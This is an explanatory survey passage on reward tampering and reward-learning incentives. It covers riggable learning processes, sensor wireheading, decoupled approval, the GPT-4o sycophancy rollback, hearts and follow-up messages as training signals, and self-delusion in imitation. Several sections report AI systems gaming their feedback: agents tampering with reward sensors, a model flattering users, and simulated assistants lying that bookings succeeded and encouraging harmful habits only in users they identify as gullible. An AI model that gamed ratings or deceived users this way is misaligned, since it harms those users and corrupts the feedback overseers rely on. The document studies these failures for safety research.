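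### The parents in a grid world

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a grid world of twelve squares. Money lay one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent received a parent's answer by stepping onto their square. The money was worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope was worth 1 under R_D, and every step cost 0.1. If the agent asked neither parent, it gave each reward function a probability of 1/2.

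The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared the standard agent, which adopted the first answer it heard, with a second agent that learned only from what the mother would say. They trained each agent 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
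| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father and followed his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asked the father and followed his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

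In the first row, the standard agent walked to the mother and back to get an answer it could already predict. Its learning process gave R_B a probability of 1 only if the history contained her answer, so predicting the answer wasn't enough. The second agent went straight to the money.

The second row is more worrying. Asking either parent would have given the standard agent R_D, under which it could earn at most 1. It asked nobody, so it kept an equal mixture of the two reward functions, under which the money was worth 5. It took the money and earned a nominal reward of 4.9, when the correct reward was −0.1.

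In the third row, the process was unriggable, but the standard agent still chose its source for the wrong reason, asking the father because he was closer. When the parents disagreed, which was half the time, it went for the wrong object and lost 0.3.

The comparison somewhat favours the second agent because the researchers scored both agents by the mother's answer, which the second agent was built to follow. If the father had been right in the third row, the standard agent would have earned 5.2 and the second agent 2.25. An uninfluenceable process stops an agent from steering towards an easier goal, but the designer can still pick the wrong parent.

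### Giving up reward with certainty

The trip to the mother in the first row lowered the agent's reward under both reward functions. Walking straight to the money would have earned 9.9 instead of 9.5 under R_B, and −0.1 instead of −0.5 under R_D. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might end up with.

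The best policy for an unriggable process provably never sacrifices reward with certainty. It can also be proved that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

A small change to the original example is enough to make the child sacrifice reward for a more convenient goal. When the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it sacrifices nothing by asking its mother. Suppose 1 is subtracted from both reward functions whenever it asks her. Asking her is then worse by 1 whichever career is right, but the child still does it, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father.

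The theorem shows that such a relabelling exists, but not that any particular system has reward functions like the relabelled ones. A riggable process could run for years without the agent finding a way to gain reward by steering it. The guarantee for unriggable processes is also limited, because the chess agent's inversion doesn't count as a sacrifice under this definition.

### Learning from what people would have said

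Armstrong and colleagues give a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The second agent in the grid world is an example of it. The designer picks a default policy π, and the agent learns from the feedback that people would have given if it had followed that policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

In the grid world, the default was to walk east, which led to the mother.

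They explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change which function that was. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own and put it there. If it is told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put its own there, but that is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

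Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it might affect. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to the reward. The path exists when the agent can change the reward function, and it disappears when the reward depends on what would have happened without the agent. Even when a path exists, the agent may have no incentive to influence the variable.

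The disadvantage of counterfactual learning is that the agent has to infer something it may never observe. In the grid world, it could walk to the mother and ask, but once somebody has switched the agent on, nobody can open the envelope from the world in which it stayed off. Someone also has to choose the default, and if it is a poor one, the agent learns the wrong goal just as reliably as it would have learned the right one from a good default.

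An algebraic alternative adds a correction to the reward function after each action, so that the function's average stays what it would have been under the default. If the default is to ask the mother, and the child knows that she would say "banker" and its father "doctor", then asking the father adds R_B − R_D to his answer, R_D, which leaves R_B. The correction makes any learning process unriggable, but not necessarily uninfluenceable. In the chess example the correction is zero, so the agent can still invert its reward. The corrected reward functions can also be odd mixtures, such as 1.5 times one goal minus half of another, which penalise the agent for achieving something that nobody objected to.

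### Barring actions that bias the evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) restrict which actions the agent may take. In their model, an action leads to a state s, and a person whose true utility function is u responds with the reward u(s). The agent may receive a different reward if its action altered the sensor. The agent treats the reward r it receives as evidence about u, an approach they call value reinforcement learning.

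An agent that treats reward as evidence can still have an incentive to alter its sensor. Suppose a chess agent can move to a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent plans to lose and fix its sensor at +1, the reward it will see fits only the second function. It would then be certain that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent like this ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

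De Font-Reaulx expected an agent to disregard a signal that it had manufactured. To do so, it has to recognise when it has manufactured one, which may be hard to build into a neural network whose internal states nobody can read. Everitt and Hutter's condition avoids this by comparing two of the agent's own predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that it will see reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that the state is truly worth r, given its current beliefs about u. The agent may take an action only if

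B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The plan to lose and fix the sensor fails this test, because the agent is certain to see +1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to losing being worth +1.

If an action passes the test, the agent's expected belief about u after seeing the reward equals its belief before seeing it, which is the martingale condition again. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They prove that the restricted agent values each action by the average utility of the resulting state under its current beliefs. Losing is then worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where its sensor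 reported the maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

Like unriggability, the test can let an agent learn the opposite of the truth. If both utility functions had a probability of 1/2, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would pass. Everitt and Hutter show that their agent gains nothing from such a swap, but it takes only one action and receives only one reward, so it never acts on what it has learned. Armstrong and colleagues' chess agent benefits from the inversion later, during the game. Everitt and Hutter list the extension to several steps as an open problem. The designer also has to supply a prior over utility functions that agrees with the agent's predictions wherever the sensor is intact. In the simulation, two states where the sensor was known to be intact were enough to work out this prior for ten utility functions,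 but nobody knows how many such states a realistic agent would need.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, leave the agent free to take any action but change which action the feedback concerns. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor to judge the other, k. If δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of k, and c is whatever the agent's action did to the feedback, the agent receives δ(s, k) + c and updates its parameters θ by

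Δθ = α · [δ(s, k) + c] · ∇ log π(k | s),

where α is the learning rate.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. With ordinary feedback, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled feedback, if the agent presses the button a fraction p of the time, its ratings average 1 + 10p for working and 10p for pressing, so working averages 1 higher however often the agent presses.

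The general proof works the same way. The corruption c doesn't depend on k, and ∇ log π(k | s) averages to zero over k, so c has no effect on the expected update. The proof assumes that the agent's action shifts the ratings of all possible queries equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. If the button instead added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, the average rating would be 1 for working and 10p for pressing. An agent that pressed the button more than a tenth of the time would then learn to press it more. They suggest, but haven't proved, that the method might still work if such actions are rare enough at first, as it would in this example.

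The experiments used a three-dimensional simulation in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change it by moving the blocks. The experiments compared agents that received approval of their own actions with agents that received decoupled approval, using two standard kinds of algorithm: Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The reference agent received its true rewards through a channel it couldn't touch.

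| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of its own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval and having the agent consider only its next action. Agents trained this way didn't go looking for the blocks, but they did tamper when they came across them. This matches a later proof by Farquhar and colleagues that, in a causal model of MONA, the agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards but still has one to control the approval of its current action. Decoupling addresses this remaining incentive and cut tampering by a further half to two thirds.

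Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector noticed tampering. The agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without setting off the detector. Results for ordinary agents varied by about 20 points between runs, so the penalty may not have increased tampering, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

In these experiments, a network trained on the true rewards, rather than a person, gave the approval over roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, without seeing their results. Decoupling therefore reduces tampering but relies even more on the supervisor's foresight.

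### Feedback that people can revise

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If a user may change the goal next week, what the agent does this week can affect whether and how the user changes it. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

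This is a serious drawback, because several of the methods described earlier depend on people revising the goal. Christiano and colleagues found that people had to keep providing labels throughout training, and Marklund and colleagues proposed updating objectives while the agent works. Suppose Alice would object to lava only after seeing her robot drive towards it. If the robot learns from what she would have said had it stayed switched off, it will never receive that objection. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

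A language model can influence feedback that comes from comparing its own answers. Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when an agent influences how people train or update its reward function. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that a model can skew the comparisons through the answers it offers, without changing the labels. They deliberately trained a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then applied ordinary RLHF, which raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 percent to 100 percent.

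The evaluator, another language model, preferred the answer without the word in 79 percent of otherwise similar pairs. But in 41 percent of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. A survey of human evaluators found a similar imbalance, of 36 percent to 1.3 percent. The reward model trained on the evaluator's labels scored the answer with the word higher in 77 percent of otherwise similar pairs, roughly the opposite of the evaluator's preference. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the word and quality, selecting the highest-scoring of several answers no longer made the word more common. What the reward model learned therefore depended on which policy had written the answers, and this dependence makes a process riggable.

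Skewed labels did not cause all of the increase. Four independent reward models gave higher scores to text without the word, yet the word became more common when they were used to pick the best of up to 16 answers, because the better answers contained it. A person who cared only about quality would have made the same picks. When Hahm and colleagues instead used the skewed labels to train two models without the built-in link, the word's share rose only from 10 to 21 percent in one and from 11 to 15 percent in the other.

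With fresh labels, the word spread much more slowly by the fifth round of comparisons, largely because both answers in most of the new pairs contained it, so those pairs gave no evidence about it. Answer quality also improved more slowly. Two of three reward models designed to resist such errors kept the word to at most 59 and 67 percent of answers, but their answers beat the original model's only 64 and 70 percent of the time. With the third, every answer contained the word, and its answers won more than 90 percent of the time. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the word and quality into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

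## User reactions to a deployed assistant

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model ChatGPT used at the time. Part of the new training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Users rate an assistant's answers, but they also correct them, rephrase their questions, or leave. Unlike paid evaluators, who compare answers to questions somebody else asked, users react to answers they wanted for themselves.

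### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

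An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as something the company already used to shape its models. According to the second, more specific account, the update added a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings and, among other changes, made better use of user feedback, memory (stored notes about each user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

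OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that left out only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

The warnings before launch were weak. Offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later said that this was the wrong call.

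The A/B test was a poor way to detect the problem because its measures included thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn such ratings. The expert testers gave OpenAI much less data, but it had not trained the model to win their approval.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let volunteers try some updates before launch. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B test results looked good.

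### What a thumbs-up is worth

Some made-up figures show what flattery does to a rating as evidence.

| | Thumbs-up for good advice | Thumbs-up for bad advice | Likelihood ratio of a thumbs-up | Belief that the advice is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant flatters | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| After it flatters | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 0.52 |

Before the change, a thumbs-up doubles the odds that the advice was good. Afterwards it barely changes them, and a developer would need eleven independent thumbs-up to get as much evidence as one gave before. Users may be just as sincere as before, but the rating is less informative because the assistant has learned through training to get it in a way that doesn't depend on the quality of the advice.

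Training would push the assistant toward flattery because, in the same figures, replacing bad advice with good advice raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 30 percentage points, while keeping the bad advice and flattering the user raises it by 45. Once the assistant flatters everyone, better advice adds only 5 points, so there is much less pressure to improve it.

The assistant's advice can therefore get worse while its ratings improve. Suppose 70 percent of the advice is good before the update and only 50 percent afterwards. The share of answers with a thumbs-up still rises, from 51 percent to about 78 percent. A careful analyst might notice a problem, since at the old rates even perfect advice would have earned a thumbs-up only 60 percent of the time. To find out what had changed, the developer would have to ask someone else to grade a sample of the rated answers. Those grades would give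 the correct ratio of 1.07 and prevent overconfidence, but they wouldn't restore the lost information.

### Hearts as a reward

Developers have good reasons to use this data anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that paid evaluators follow researchers' guidelines, and that their judgements may not match everyday users' priorities. Users' reactions also keep arriving after launch and need no separate labelling. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in April 2025, so even rare reactions can provide a lot of data.

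Han and colleagues work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts as a feedback signal partly because hearts correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up.

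Meta trained a reward model on a million chatbot replies to predict how likely a user was to react with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The correlation is strong, but Meta had not optimised any of the ten versions for hearts.

The team then combined the heart model with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent at 0.3. If the starting rate was near one in a thousand, a 28 percent rise would be about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3.

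The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much optimisation, the model kept ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users of this chatbot often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye is an easy way to get one. The heart model also tended to penalise appropriate refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues conclude that hearts are a solid proxy for satisfaction, but they warn that the heart model mainly captures positive tone and should be used alongside other checks.

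Another limitation is that hearts are rare. The training data counts every reply without a heart as a negative example. Suppose useful replies get a heart 0.2 percent of the time and useless ones 0.1 percent. A heart then favours the reply being useful by a likelihood ratio of 2, but a missing heart favours it being useless by a ratio of only 1.001. Almost all of the labels therefore carry almost no information, and a model needs an enormous number of them to learn anything.

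### What users write next

A follow-up message can be much more specific than a heart. If someone asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?", the request shows what was missing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such messages in two public collections of conversations, one from Chatbot Arena and the other, WildChat, from users who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs.

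One study labelled every user message after the first in just over a hundred conversations. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error with or without a correction, or asked for something the answer had left out.

Praise was rare, and its meaning depended on who gave it. The requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average in WildChat but lower in the Chatbot Arena data, where many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who trained a model to repeat whatever earned praise would be training it partly on praise for breaking those rules.

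Finding the feedback automatically was also difficult. When Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

The researchers then tested whether complaints help train a model. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to users' requests, sometimes with the user's complaint as input and sometimes without it. They trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on sets of 20,000 of these answers. They scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written for testing, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the results for WildChat.

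| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, since training on answers to random requests gave most of it in three of the four columns. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows their requests less closely. Another, simpler problem may be that one person's complaint about a missing label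 is good evidence of what that person wanted, but weaker evidence of what the next person who asks for a chart will want.

The evidence for the usefulness of user feedback is more favourable within the same conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that answers revised with the user's feedback were consistently better than answers revised without it, by 6.2 percentage points for the open model GPT-OSS. This suggests that users point out faults the model could not find by rereading its own answer.

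Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from follow-up messages without first sorting them into praise and complaints. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the answer, the model computes two probabilities, one from the original conversation and one with the user's message added to the prompt. The learning signal is

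Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

Training makes a token more likely if its Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. If the probability of continuing after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the objection is in the prompt (again, made-up figures), Aᵢ is −1.8 and the model learns to stop sooner. An irrelevant message should barely change the probabilities, so their ratio stays near 1 and its logarithm, Aᵢ, stays near zero.

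The prompt tells the model to use the user's message as guidance. This matters because the objection is far more likely after a long answer than after a bare "YES". A model that only tried to infer which answer came before the objection would therefore make the long answer more probable, the opposite of what the user wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. The answers in these conversations came from older GPT models, not from the models being trained. Most benchmark scores rose by less than three points or hardly changed. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, where the smallest model rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but the same model fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts. These modest gains came from data that companies usually throw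 away.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. In practice, the signal depends on how the model interprets the user's message. If a user writes "finally, someone who understands me" after a flattering answer, the model may well interpret this as a reason to flatter more.

The method also learns nothing from users who leave after one answer. The researchers dropped about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 original conversations for this reason. Some of those users presumably had what they needed and others had given up, but the logs look the same in both cases.

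### Learning which users to mislead

Each time a company retrains its model on user feedback, the model has another chance to learn what earns a good rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained model of 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and used the new model in the next round.

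They built four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the model learned to give it.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users who asked whether to try something risky rated the model higher if they did it and enjoyed it, and the model learned to leave out the dangers.
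- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started out almost entirely harmless in most settings.

Not everyone rewards bad therapy, so the team divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, and the others did not. Notes about each user, much like ChatGPT's memory, described the gameable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

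Training on user ratings rewards a model for encouraging only gameable users, if it can identify them. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4, and 2 percent of users are gameable. Encouraging everybody would reduce the average rating by 3.84, but encouraging only the 2 percent would raise it by 0.08. To raise the average by relying on a cue, the model needs one that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others, so that a user who shows it is more likely than not to be gameable. The model has then learned how these users rate, but not what is good for them or what they would want on reflection.

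The cue doesn't have to mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When nothing distinguished the groups at the start, the model had to tell them apart by talking to them. It then acted harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

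Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in data from standard safety training, which improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

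Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original, because the test questions rarely contained the cue. When the model reasoned in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The simulated users are the main weakness of the study. The booking tool failed every time, and risky choices always turned out to be enjoyable. The models are also small by current standards, the largest having 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic and argue that their results matter as long as some real users give ratings like the simulated ones. That seems plausible, though the experiments can't show how often a commercial assistant would find such users or act on what it found.

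### Which version of the person counts

An assistant may change what a person wants, as well as how well their ratings reflect it. A user who at first wants frank criticism of their writing may, after a year of praise, sincerely want praise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of these wishes the assistant should then serve.

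One paper models a person as having a cognitive state θ at each moment, and each state has its own reward function for judging what the assistant does. The assistant's actions can change θ. The paper compares eight ways of choosing which state's judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through that moment | It rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
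| The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any manipulation is acceptable if the final person approves |
| The person's at the start | The assistant gains nothing by changing later wishes | It can lock in early wishes, or make the later person miserable |
| The person's as they would have developed without the assistant | People may still change on their own | It gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward influence |
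| The person's at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't affect how they develop | It rules out influence | The assistant may be able to do very little |
| The person's right now, with no planning ahead | The assistant can't plan to exploit later wishes | A single step can be enough to influence someone, and the assistant is less capable |
| One state that somebody has picked as the right one | Some judgements are better than others | Somebody has to pick, and serving that state can still change the person away from it |
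| Every state's, none of which may be worse off than without the assistant | No version of the person loses | If they disagree enough, only doing nothing is allowed |

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate the first exposure and values it at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so an assistant that maximises the sum of his reactions over three or more steps will convert him. They argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this when they maximise clicks over time.

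Relying on the person's initial wishes avoids this if Bob starts out sceptical. It doesn't help Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then values each further step at −10.

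The last row of the table is one of their own proposals. A policy π is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every state θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from state θ. Among the acceptable policies, the assistant then picks one that can't be improved for one state without making it worse for another. In Bob's case the sceptic and the believer want opposite things, so the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

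More feedback would not resolve this, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the assistant knows how the person would judge everything in every state and how each action would change that person. The numbers alone are not enough to resolve it either. The same figures that describe Bob could describe a man who hates exercise until he has taken it up, and many people would want the assistant to push that man.

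After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of clickbait, which pleases users at first but later loses their trust, so a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. But they also prove, for a simple class of cases where a change to the person is permanent, that looking far enough ahead can create a reason to make that change. This happens whenever the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the original person could ever be. A user who has come to depend on praise, and is happier with it than they ever were with criticism, would count as a success by this measure.

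## An agent that takes its own actions as evidence

The user's reactions in a conversation log can be evidence of what the user wants. The log also contains the assistant's answers, but the assistant can't learn what the user wants from an answer it chose itself, just as the assistant in the first worked example learned nothing by picking the short answer. A language model doesn't automatically make this distinction, because it learns by predicting text that people wrote, and what people write often does reveal what they know.

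In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse what happens when a model that has learned to predict an expert starts to act in the expert's place. The model can treat its own actions as evidence about the world, an error they call self-delusion.

### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns to predict these rounds, but it sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside.

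The model infers correctly when it observes the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the probability for that box rises to 1, because the expert wouldn't have opened it otherwise.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it samples from its prediction of what the expert would do, and gets box 1. If it then goes on predicting as before, it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had sampled that instead. The correct probability is still 1/2, and half the time the box will contain a frog, which the model had given probability zero. A larger model or more recordings of the expert wouldn't help, because the model's predictions about the expert are already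 correct.

### Seeing and doing

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a farmer's lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing an action and taking it. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs. Suppose it runs on 80 percent of days in the dry season and 20 percent in the wet season, and the two seasons are equally long. Someone who sees it running can infer odds of 4 to 1 that it is the dry season, but someone who turns it on themselves learns nothing about the season by doing so.

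A confounder is a variable, like the season, that influences both an action and what follows it. In the box example, the confounder is the location of the prize, which determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside that box.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observed result. If somebody who knew θ chose the action, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

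If the agent chose the action without knowing θ, the action is an intervention, and

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) has dropped out because the agent was equally likely to choose this action whatever θ was. The factor for the result remains, so an agent that opens box 1 and finds a frog can still conclude that the prize is in box 2. Ortega and colleagues state the general rule that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

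Applying the rule requires knowing what caused what. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the agent named, naming box 1 would guarantee that the prize was there. Similarly, if an assistant's short answers had led a user to prefer brevity, the assistant would be right to expect that preference.

An agent's past action can be evidence if the agent has lost the information that led to it. Suppose an assistant reads a note that a user likes brevity, answers briefly, and then loses the note. Its brief answer is now evidence of what the note said. But if the assistant still has everything it knew when it answered, the answer adds no evidence.

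### Imitating an expert over many rounds

The error grows when the agent acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. One arm paid out 75 percent of the time, and each of the others paid out 25 percent of the time. An imperfect expert would pull the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator knew all these numbers, but not which arm was best.

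Suppose the imitator counts its own pulls as evidence. Pulling arm 3 is then 6-to-1 evidence (0.6/0.1) that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is the best arm. If the pull gives no reward, that is 3-to-1 evidence the other way. A failed pull of arm 3 therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than arm 1.

In one run of 20 rounds, arm 1 was the best, but the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. Based on the wins and losses alone, the odds were almost 20,000 to 1 in favour of arm 1 over arm 3. Counting the pulls as evidence too changes the odds to about 31 billion to 1 in favour of arm 3. In another run the imitator settled mostly on arm 2, and in a third it happened to find arm 1.

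In three runs where the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and then pulled arm 1 in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Six runs are only an illustration, but Ortega and colleagues cite proofs that this strategy converges on the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

The successful strategy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis θ at random from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true, and updates its beliefs only on the result. Its actions vary while it is uncertain and become more consistent as results accumulate. Here the method follows from imitating an expert while treating one's own actions as interventions, although researchers often present it as a heuristic for balancing exploration against reward.

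### Training an agent to ignore its own choices

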